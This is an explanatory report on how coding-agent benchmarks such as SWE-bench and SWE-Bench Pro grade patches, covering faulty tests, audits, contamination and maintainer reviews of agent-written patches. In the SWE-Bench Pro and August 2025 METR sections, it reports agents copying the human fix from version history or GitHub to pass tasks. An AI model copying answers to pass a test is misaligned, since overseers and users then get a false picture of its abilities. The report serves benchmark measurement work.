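# Proof-of-Concept and Production-Complete Work in the Measurement of AI Coding Agents

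## What coding benchmarks score and what a finished change contains

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop to carry out a software task. The program that gives the model its tools and runs the loop is called the harness. Companies that build coding agents usually report the agents' ability as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way. Most coding benchmarks count a task as solved when the agent's change passes a set of tests, which are short programs that run the changed code and compare the result with the expected one. These are called hidden tests because the agent has no access to them while it works.

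A software project deciding whether to release the same change applies a wider standard. The change must work, fit the existing code, leave other features intact, include its own tests and documentation, and stay easy to change in later years. Code that solves the central problem but lacks some of these things is proof-of-concept work, while a change the project could ship as it stands is production-complete work. Passing hidden tests is decent evidence of proof-of-concept work, but it is much less clear how much it reveals about production-complete work, and the answer matters more as scores rise.

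### From bug report to release

Much of the evidence comes from open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to, usually through the hosting site GitHub. A change typically begins with an issue, a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. Someone then writes a patch, the set of edits meant to resolve the issue, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers decide whether to accept it.

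A contributor's work normally includes more than the fix. *Submitting patches*, part of the contributor rules for Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, describes the code as an essential part of a solution but "not the only part". It also asks for a regression test, which guards against the bug's return. Under Django's checklist for reviewers, the test for a bug fix should fail before the fix is applied, and a new feature needs a release note and tests that exercise all of its code. A patch enters the review queue only when the boxes "Needs documentation", "Needs tests" and "Patch needs improvement" are all unticked on its ticket.

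Next, many projects use a continuous integration service to run the test suite and style checkers on each submitted version. A human reviewer then reads the patch. Django's *Triaging tickets* describes this step as downloading the patch, trying it out, confirming that it contains tests and documentation, running the test suite and leaving feedback. Google's *What to look for in a code review* puts overall design first, including whether the change belongs in the codebase and integrates well with the rest of the system. Reviewers often ask for changes, and the author revises and resubmits. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by a research group that measures what AI systems can do, stresses that benchmarks lack this exchange, since the agent submits once and gets no feedback.

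Once satisfied, a maintainer merges the pull request into the project's main code. Upkeep then begins, and it can expose faults that every earlier step missed. Lincoln Loop's *How a Single Test Revealed a Bug in Django 6.0* describes a website that misbehaved after an upgrade from Django 5.2.9 to 6.0. A web address can carry several values under one key, but after the upgrade only the last value survived. Django's developers had extended the feature that builds such addresses, and none of the existing tests covered a key with several values. The developer who found the fault wrote a test that passed on the old version and failed on the new one, opened a ticket and attempted a fix. Even careful projects with strict rules ship incomplete changes, so "production-complete" is best understood as a standard that projects try to meet but sometimes miss.

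### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the most influential benchmark of this kind, from that history of issues and pull requests. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human change and discarded any task that would not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. The original human change behind each task is its reference patch, and the median patch edits about 15 lines in a single function.

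For each task the agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project as it stood before the human fix. It does not receive the reference patch or the tests that came with it. Jimenez and colleagues describe the grading as follows:

1. The grading program resets the project to its state before the human fix and installs it.
2. It adds the test files from the original pull request.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit onto the code, the program attempts a simple repair, and if that fails too, the task scores zero.
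4. It runs the tests and records which ones pass.
5. It compares the results with two lists prepared in advance from the behaviour of the reference patch.

One list holds the fail-to-pass tests, which failed on the old code and passed once the human fix was in. They show whether the agent has dealt with the issue. The other holds the pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the human fix and so should go on passing. They are there to catch regressions. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. In simplified form, the rule in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, the documentation of the grading code, is:

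```python
resolved = (
    all(passes(t) for t in fail_to_pass)
    and all(passes(t) for t in pass_to_pass)
)
```

The benchmark score is the share of tasks for which `resolved` is true. A patch that fixes the issue but breaks one listed test gets no credit, and neither does one that passes only eight of nine fail-to-pass tests.

Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the grading program runs only the tests in the files that the original pull request touched. A patch can therefore damage a distant feature without failing the task. Tests and documentation that the agent writes do not count towards the result, and no person reads the code. SWE-bench labels its two groups of tests "Resolution" and "Maintenance", but "Maintenance" means only that old tests still pass, not that the new code will be easy to maintain.

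Scores have risen a long way under this rule. The best model in the original study, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of the tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became the version most companies reported. By February 2026 the best score on it had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The two figures come from different task sets, so they are not strictly comparable. OpenAI stopped reporting the score at that point, citing faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

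### A patch that passes and is not finished

Even sound tests leave room for unfinished work. Suppose that a small project reads lists of tags and authors from a settings file. Its code, before any change, contains this:

```python
# settings.py
def read_tags(line):
    return line.split(",")

def read_authors(line):
    return line.split(",")

# text.py: a helper that the rest of the project uses
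def split_list(line):
    return [part.strip() for part in line.split(",")]
```

A user reports that the line `red, blue` produces the tags `"red"` and `" blue"`, with a stray space in front of the second. An agent submits this patch:

```python
def read_tags(line):
    return line.replace(", ", ",").split(",")
```

The hidden tests are these:

```python
# fail-to-pass
assert read_tags("red, blue") == ["red", "blue"]

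# pass-to-pass
assert read_tags("red,blue") == ["red", "blue"]
assert read_authors("Ada,Grace") == ["Ada", "Grace"]
```

All three pass, so the issue would count as resolved under SWE-bench's rule, but a maintainer would probably send the patch back. Two spaces after the comma still leave a stray space, and the patch doesn't fix the same fault in `read_authors`. The project already has a helper that trims spaces properly, and a one-line call to it in each function would have been shorter and more reliable. The agent added no test, so a later edit could bring the bug back unnoticed. If the manual tells users not to put spaces after commas, it is now wrong.

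A grader produces a false positive when it passes a wrong or incomplete patch, and a false negative when it fails a valid one, for instance because a hidden test requires a function name that does not appear in the issue.

Jimenez and colleagues saw much the same habits in real output when they examined 11 patches for the SWE-bench paper, generated by Claude 2 and a model they had trained themselves. The patches solved the immediate problem but largely ignored the project's style and seldom used its existing code, while many of the human patches made wider structural improvements that prevented future issues. Eleven patches from 2023 reveal little about current agents, but the paper also makes a more durable point about method. Running tests is not enough to establish that generated code is reliable, because the code can pass and still be less comprehensive, efficient or readable than a person's.

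### Six parts of a complete change

The rules and review guides of projects like Django overlap enough to support a working definition of a production-complete change, although requirements vary by project and by type of change. A typo fix, for example, needs no new test. The definition has six parts, listed here with an assessment of the invented patch.

| Part | What it requires | The comma patch |
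|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour | The change does what the issue calls for, including close variants of the reported case | Partly: one space works, two do not |
| No regressions | Whatever worked before still works | Yes |
| Integration and project conventions | The change follows the project's structure and style, uses its existing helpers and reaches every place with the same fault | No |
| Tests | New tests fail without the change and pass with it | No |
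| Documentation | Manuals and release notes match the new behaviour, where users would notice it | No |
| Maintainability | Another developer can understand, repair and extend the code at reasonable cost | Doubtful: the project now has one more way to split a list |

SWE-bench's grading directly measures core behaviour and regressions, but only as far as the listed tests cover them. A high score is at best indirect evidence about the other four parts. An agent that understands a codebase well enough to fix its bugs may also be good at following its conventions, but those conventions are not part of the grading.

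The parts also overlap. The comma patch is poorly integrated, which makes it harder to maintain and leaves the bug in the authors' list. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about which part a fault belongs to, and about whether a given lapse in style should hold up a merge.

The underlying distinction is much older than language models. Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360 in the 1960s and later wrote *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a book of essays on why large software projects run late. He starts from newspaper stories about two programmers in a garage who outdo large industrial teams, and asks why such pairs have not replaced the teams. He answers that the pair produces a different object, a program that is complete in itself and ready for its author to run on the machine where it was written.

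Brooks describes two ways to make a program more useful. It becomes a "programming product" when anybody can run, test, repair and extend it. This requires code general enough for many kinds of input, a substantial bank of test cases and thorough documentation. Brooks estimates that a programming product costs at least three times as much as a working program that does the same job. A program can also become a component of a "programming system", a collection of programs that work together. Its inputs and outputs must match precisely defined interfaces, it must stay within a set budget of memory and computer time, and its developers must test it in combination with the other components. This also costs at least three times as much. A "programming systems product" meets both sets of requirements and costs nine times as much as the original program. Brooks calls it the truly useful object and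 the goal of most system programming. In a later chapter, *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks adds that the two factors of three are essentially independent, which is why they multiply.

These multiples are one experienced manager's rule of thumb from the mainframe era, and they concern whole programs. A patch to an existing project starts with the interfaces, test suite and manual already in place, so there is no reason to expect the remaining work on a bug fix to be eight times the fix. The list of missing work still applies to patches. Brooks's "product" covers roughly the tests, documentation and maintainability in the table, and the "system" covers integration and much of the risk of regressions. His warning about estimates also applies. He observed that programmers judge productivity by how fast they can write the program, but an employer needs the product.

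### Two readings of a score

A benchmark score can help compare models or estimate the share of real work an agent can finish. A model that resolves 70% of the tasks is probably a better coder than one that resolves 60%. METR accepts that benchmarks are useful for such comparisons, but argues against naively assuming that a model with a score of 60% can resolve 60% of real open-source issues.

A little arithmetic shows what the absolute reading assumes. Let *s* be the share of tasks in which the agent's patch passes the hidden tests, *a* the share of those passing patches that the project would accept, and *b* the share of failing patches that it would accept anyway. The share of tasks that the agent really finishes is then

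*f* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

The score *s* equals *f* when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, or when the two kinds of error cancel out. If *s* is 60%, *b* is 0 and projects would accept two-thirds of the passing patches (*a* = 2/3), the agent finishes 40% of the tasks. The true value of *a* may well be lower, because maintainers who reviewed passing patches for METR would have rejected about half of them. However, they also rejected some human patches that their projects had merged.

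Benchmark scores can still be used to compare models when the grading has a large error, as long as the error is about the same for every model. The comparison fails when models differ in how much of their passing work is acceptable. For example, a model that scores 60% and has half of its passing work accepted finishes 30% of the tasks, while a model that scores 55% and has three-fifths accepted finishes 33%. Comparisons also need to use the same harness for every model. Brand and Denain report that a custom harness raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 62.3% to 70.2%, which is as large as many of the gaps between rival models.

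Reading a score as an absolute measure also requires that the tasks resemble the work, which better grading cannot ensure. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They estimated that only three of the 500 would probably take more than four hours. Bug fixes make up 87% of the set, and almost half of the tasks come from Django. The selection also favours issues with clear descriptions and a well-defined solution. Brand and Denain conclude from this that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own, but would not show how well they handle design, new features or vague requests.

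SWE-bench does not prompt agents to include proper tests, and it gives them no reviewer comments to act on. An agent that leaves out a test might have written a good one if asked. METR therefore does not treat the rejected patches as proof of a fixed limit on what agents can do, and thinks it likely that better prompting would remove many of the faults in code quality.

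## Audits of benchmark tests and task descriptions

Converting a benchmark score into a share of finished work requires knowing how many passing patches are unacceptable and how many failing patches are acceptable. Several groups have tried to find out by checking the tasks' issue text, hidden tests and reference patches against one another. The two best-known audits, both by OpenAI, mostly found tests that reject valid work, which makes agents look worse than they are. Evidence of faulty work that passes comes mainly from academic studies that wrote extra tests.

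### What the tasks in SWE-bench Verified ask for

The reference patches in SWE-bench Verified are small, as expected, since about 90% of the tasks should take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Brand and Denain report an average of 5 changed lines for tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 14 for those rated at 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 for those rated at one to four hours. These time ratings may be too low. METR had engineers fix four of the issues rated at under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, but four issues are far too few to use for correcting the ratings.

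Brand and Denain also inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, and rejected 14 for unclear descriptions or overly restrictive tests. Extrapolating from this, they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are invalid, which they considered relatively low.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published a much less favourable audit. It covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the issue did not specify, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that the issue did not mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

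One of the tasks comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors. The issue is a request for diagrams that use type annotations. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working solution with a differently named function fails before any test runs. Another task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The original pull request fixed three issues, but the task description contains only one of them. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

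OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited (59.4%), so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty by its standard. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved, and faulty tasks may have caused many of those failures. Brand and Denain had rejected only 35% of the hard tasks they inspected, even though they describe their criteria as very strict. Both audits depend on a reviewer's judgment of what an issue leaves unspecified, and reviewers clearly differ about that.

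OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because of contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. The risk was always high, because the 12 projects are public and, as Brand and Denain note, half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that is not explicitly requested in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

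To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the reference patch and the tests, and a judge model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's ID number. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so it is unclear how many points contamination adds to a score.

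Contamination and overly strict tests make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't give, an agent that writes its own valid fix will fail, while one that has memorized the human fix can supply the name.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had introduced this benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) to correct several weaknesses of its predecessor. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. To limit contamination, they chose open-source projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and bought private code from start-ups. They counted 161 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that needed changes to only one or two lines, and excluded such small tasks from the new benchmark. The average reference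 patch in SWE-Bench Pro changes 107 lines across four files. Human writers rewrote the task descriptions, adding a list of requirements and, where relevant, the function and class names that the tests use. Reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

The best pass rate on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited these tasks too, and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two parallel reviews:

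- Investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each task inside its project. They could run tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the description from an ambiguity that the project's conventions would settle. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before they looked at the filter's analysis.

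The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the two counts exclude any broken tasks among them.

Other audits found many broken tasks, though their estimates vary with how they define "broken". An independent audit of the whole public set, described in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, removed only tasks with published evidence of a specific fault, which amounted to 113 of the 731, or 15%.

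An agent that scores 80.3% on a benchmark in which about 30% of the tasks are broken must have passed some of the broken tasks. Even if all of its failures were on broken tasks, the broken tasks it passed would make up between 8% and 14% of the benchmark. One explanation is that broken tasks are seldom impossible to pass. A strict test rejects some valid patches, but an agent can still happen to make the choice that the test expects.

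Copying is another explanation. The software environments for SWE-Bench Pro included each project's full version history, which contained the human fix. The start-up Datacurve found that some agents looked it up, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so in more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed, and these runs accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did so. These figures come from roughly 90 runs per model, judged by a language model. Even so, a loophole that only some models use also undermines comparisons between models. The analysis firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index for this reason in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

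### Which way each fault moves the score

OpenAI sorted the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro into four groups, and most of the faults would lower an agent's score.

| Fault | What goes wrong in the grading | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details that the description leaves open, so valid patches fail | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check requirements that the description omits and an agent could not reasonably infer | Too low |
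| Misleading prompt | The description points to different behaviour from what the tests require | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature, so incomplete patches can pass | Too high |

The Decoder describes a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary in which the description called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Low test coverage is the only fault that lets incomplete work pass. The agent-assisted review classed it as the main fault in 4.1% of the public tasks, and it was the engineers' most common choice in 9.4%.

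OpenAI's audits are therefore poor evidence that scores exaggerate how complete the work is. They were also better able to find faults that make attempts fail than faults that let them wrongly pass. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could not have found an easy task with weak tests. The SWE-Bench Pro filter covered successful attempts too, but a patch that wrongly passes leaves no error message to prompt a closer look.

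To estimate how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misjudge patches, Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 randomly chosen tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that the tests passed a wrong patch in 8.5% of cases and failed a correct one in 24%. If both figures are shares of all runs, correcting the errors would raise the average score by about 15 points. Datacurve has an interest in the result because it produces a rival benchmark.

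### Passing patches that are wrong

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) carried out the first empirical study of weak tests in SWE-bench. They inspected patches by hand and discounted those that had passed only because the tests were weak or because the issue text gave the solution away. One agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. That drop combines the two problems, and Brand and Denain dispute whether the second is a flaw, pointing out that real bug reports often suggest a fix and that many projects ask for one.

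Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, isolated the effect of weak tests. They took the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran each project's entire test suite, not just the test files that the benchmark uses. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed. They also built PatchDiff, a tool that has a language model write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the reference patch, or the reverse. It found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference patch.

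Because a difference is not necessarily a mistake, Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They could not judge the other 51 because the issue did not specify how the program should behave. Extrapolating from the 22, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that these patches inflated the agents' scores by about 6 points.

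Half of the 22 wrong patches made the change requested in the issue but broke something else, while only six were partial fixes. In one SymPy task, the program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This stopped the false reports, but it also let the program accept points whose coordinates were imaginary.

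The number of weak tests a study finds depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers search for them. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. The new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks. In one task from the wider SWE-bench collection, a plotting function had to handle missing data, but the original test covered only the case where both inputs had gaps. A patch that crashed when just one input had a gap could therefore pass.

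Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote tests for the lines around each fix that the existing tests never ran. They then had a language model write incorrect patches plausible enough to pass, and added tests to catch them. This produced stronger tests for half of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

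Some of these rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the reference patch converts a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests used only text passwords. The new ones added passwords of other types, such as numbers, which 25 of the agents' patches did not handle. A careful reviewer might well want the conversion, but the new tests arguably enforce a detail nobody asked for. Every attempt to strengthen tests runs this risk, because reference patches contain incidental choices as well as necessary ones.

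*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the risk by starting from the task description. An agent breaks the description into separate requirements, compares them with the coding agent's patch and writes a test for any requirement the patch seems to violate. The test counts only if the reference patch passes it and the coding agent's patch fails it. A reviewing agent then decides, from the description alone, whether the task required the tested behaviour.

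For one recent model, GPT-5.6, this method refuted 7.6% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, which lowered the model's score from 80.5% to 74.4%. On SWE-Bench Pro, it refuted 29.2%, which lowered the score from 51.4% to 36.4%. The model and harness were the same on both benchmarks, so the difference in refutation rates comes from the tasks and their tests. Larger changes have more requirements to miss, and a single confirmed violation is enough to refute a patch.

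The result for Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, is harder to interpret. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks with hand-written graders that check observable behaviour. Yao and colleagues examined passing patches from a range of models and refuted 43.5% of them. Datacurve, using a model as judge, had found that the same graders accepted wrong patches only 0.3% of the time. The gap suggests that the two used very different standards for a correct patch. Datacurve's judge assessed whether a patch solved the problem, whereas Yao and colleagues searched for any requirement it violated. Their figure also depends on a language model's reading of the task description. The full version of their method confirmed only about half of the refutations from a version that reused tests across patches. They attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

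All these studies of added tests miss faults that a test can't trigger, so they probably underestimate how much passing work is incomplete in the wider sense.

### Failing patches that may be right

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct fixes. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged the task if both models answered no. Among tasks already classified from earlier evidence, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without.

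The pair flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In one flagged Django task, a date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. According to the issue, the code only has to stop crashing, but the hidden test passes only if the code returns the exact text `0-0-0`. On average, the top 30 leaderboard entries solved 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the rest.

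A low success rate could mean that the flagged tasks are difficult. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the tests in SWE-bench Verified that seemed too strict, and checked that the loosened tests still failed on the unfixed code and passed with the reference patch. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 61% passed. If all the patches that passed were correct, each of the 30 entries would be credited with 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks, with a median of 45.

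Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound because a loosened test can also let a wrong patch through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had previously failed then passed. In the cases they inspected, most of those patches had fixed the reported fault but missed a related one.

### Combining the two errors

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks. If 10% of its passing patches are incomplete, 8 passes should not count, which leaves 72. If 20% of its 20 failing patches are valid, it should get credit for 4 more. The true score is then 76, so the reported score is 4 points too high. In the earlier formula, *s* is 0.8, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2.

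The same error rates would have the opposite effect on a weaker agent. If it passes 30 tasks, it loses 3 and gains 14, for a true figure of 41. The errors cancel out when the incomplete passes equal the valid failures:

*s* × (1 − *a*) = (1 − *s*) × *b*, which gives *s* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*).

With these rates, the grading errors cancel out at a score of two-thirds. The benchmark understates an agent's ability below that score and overstates it above, because a high-scoring agent has many passes that could be wrong and few failures that should have been passes. If the error rates stayed the same, part of the rise in scores would come from grading errors.

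In practice the rates change. As agents improve, faulty tasks account for a larger share of their remaining failures, which raises *b*. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the top 30 entries solved, but only 5% of those that nearly all solved.

The published estimates do not settle whether strong agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified are too high or too low. Yu, Cao and colleagues' tests lowered the top 30 agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points, and Yao and colleagues' method lowered the score of the one model they ran by 6 points. By Aggarwal and Hu's count, crediting valid solutions that were marked as failures would raise a typical top entry's score by up to 9 points. The studies used different agents, so their estimates can be combined only roughly, but together they are consistent with scores anywhere from about 3 points too low to about 15 points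 too high.

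## Maintainer review of patches that passed the tests

Some faults in a patch, such as a duplicated function or an outdated manual, can't be triggered by a test, so someone has to read the patch to notice them. METR has organised two reviews of this kind for agents' work. In August 2025 its own staff examined 15 patches from one model, and in March 2026 it published the verdicts of four maintainers on 296 patches from five models. The maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They also accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that their projects had already merged, so part of the shortfall comes from strict reviewing.

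### The August 2025 study

METR's *Research Update* covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen belong to stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three to Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The issues come from METR's randomised trial, in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes more recent models as speeding developers up. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

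METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness, with a copy of the project and a working development environment. METR prompted the agent to test its solution, run any formatting checks the project provided and submit a pull request. METR then ran the tests from the human fix, which the agent had not seen. The agent's success rate was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±19 points. METR excluded several other runs in which the agent found the human fix on GitHub.

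METR's staff then picked one attempt per issue at random and had time to review 15 of them. They looked for five kinds of fault and counted a patch as mergeable only if it had none. None of the 15 patches was mergeable, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
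| Inadequate tests for major parts of the change | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-checker or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of the five faults, and a fifth of the patches had all five. The four faults other than wrong core behaviour were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. This suggests that test results are a poor guide to the rest of the work, although only four patches passed, which is very few to judge by.

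One passing patch added a function to stdlib-js that cuts a section out of text without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores in several parts. METR judged the agent's function equivalent to the human one. But the agent added unnecessary type checks and wrote its own code for counting such characters, even though the project already had a function for that. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation and had formatting errors. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make it mergeable.

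A patch for Hypothesis was tidier but wrong. Hypothesis generates test data of a given type, and the issue asked for support for type aliases, which are alternative names for types. Users can register their own data generator for a type, but the agent's code ignored any generator registered for an alias, so it failed two of the tests. METR estimated that repairing it would take 20 minutes, only slightly more than for the patch that worked.

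The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes across all 15 patches and 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours a maintainer typically needed for the whole job. METR calls these estimates very rough because its staff compared each patch with the human fix without making the repairs.

The sample is too small to support a precise acceptance rate. None of the four passing patches was mergeable, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 60%. Both projects are also large and mature, and have higher standards than much other software. The prompt did not explicitly ask for documentation or additions to the project's test suite, which were among the most common omissions. METR thinks that a prompt tailored to each project, with good examples, might have closed part of the gap. But the instructions don't explain every problem,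 because the agent was told to run the formatting checks and three of the four passing patches still had formatting, style or type errors.

### The March 2026 study

The reviewers in the first study were not the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an agent had written the patches. For its second study, METR recruited four active maintainers by email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and agents' test scores on the 95 are close to their scores on the full set. The human fixes for the tasks in the second study average about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in the first.

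The agents' patches came from earlier Epoch AI benchmark runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 265 patches that had passed the hidden tests and 31 that had failed. METR uploaded each one as a pull request to a private GitHub copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers accepted the patch or requested changes. They also gave their main reason for any rejection and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0% to 100%.

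METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. Continuous integration does not work on such old versions of the projects, so the maintainers had no automatic tests or style checks, and METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the reference patches, which METR had chosen at random and mixed in with the agents' work. They knew that people had written some of the pull requests, but not which ones. They accepted 68% of the reference patches, even though their projects had merged all of them years earlier. They rated about 85% of the reference patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected ones must have needed only a little more work.

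The maintainers saw the same issue several times with patches from different models, which could have made them harsher or more lenient over time. METR compared decisions from earlier and later rounds of review and found no sign of either.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

Maintainers who turn down a third of their projects' own merged patches would presumably turn down some equally good patches from agents. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the share of merged human patches that the maintainers accepted. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its corrected rate is 34 / 68 = 50%, meaning that they accept its patches half as often as the human ones. The test score needs no correction, because all the human patches pass the tests.

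On average, the five models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it. The standard errors were 2.2 and 2.7 points. The averages behind these gaps follow from a little algebra. If *T* is the average test score and *M* the average acceptance rate before the correction, then

*T* − *M* = 34.9 and *T* − *M* / 0.68 = 24.2,

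which gives a *T* of about 58% and an *M* of about 23%.

| Average over the five models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a patch that passed the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Tasks with a patch that maintainers accepted | 23% | 33% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| Accepted share of the passing patches | About 40% | Nearly 60% |

METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after the correction, though these averages put the figure at a little over 40%. Press reports often gave the uncorrected figures. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), for example, reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model.

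The correction depends heavily on the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 54% to 80%, and METR's standard errors do not include this uncertainty. The corrected gap would be about 16 points at 54% and 29 points at 80%. A substantial gap very likely exists, but the standard error of 2.7 points greatly understates the uncertainty about its size.

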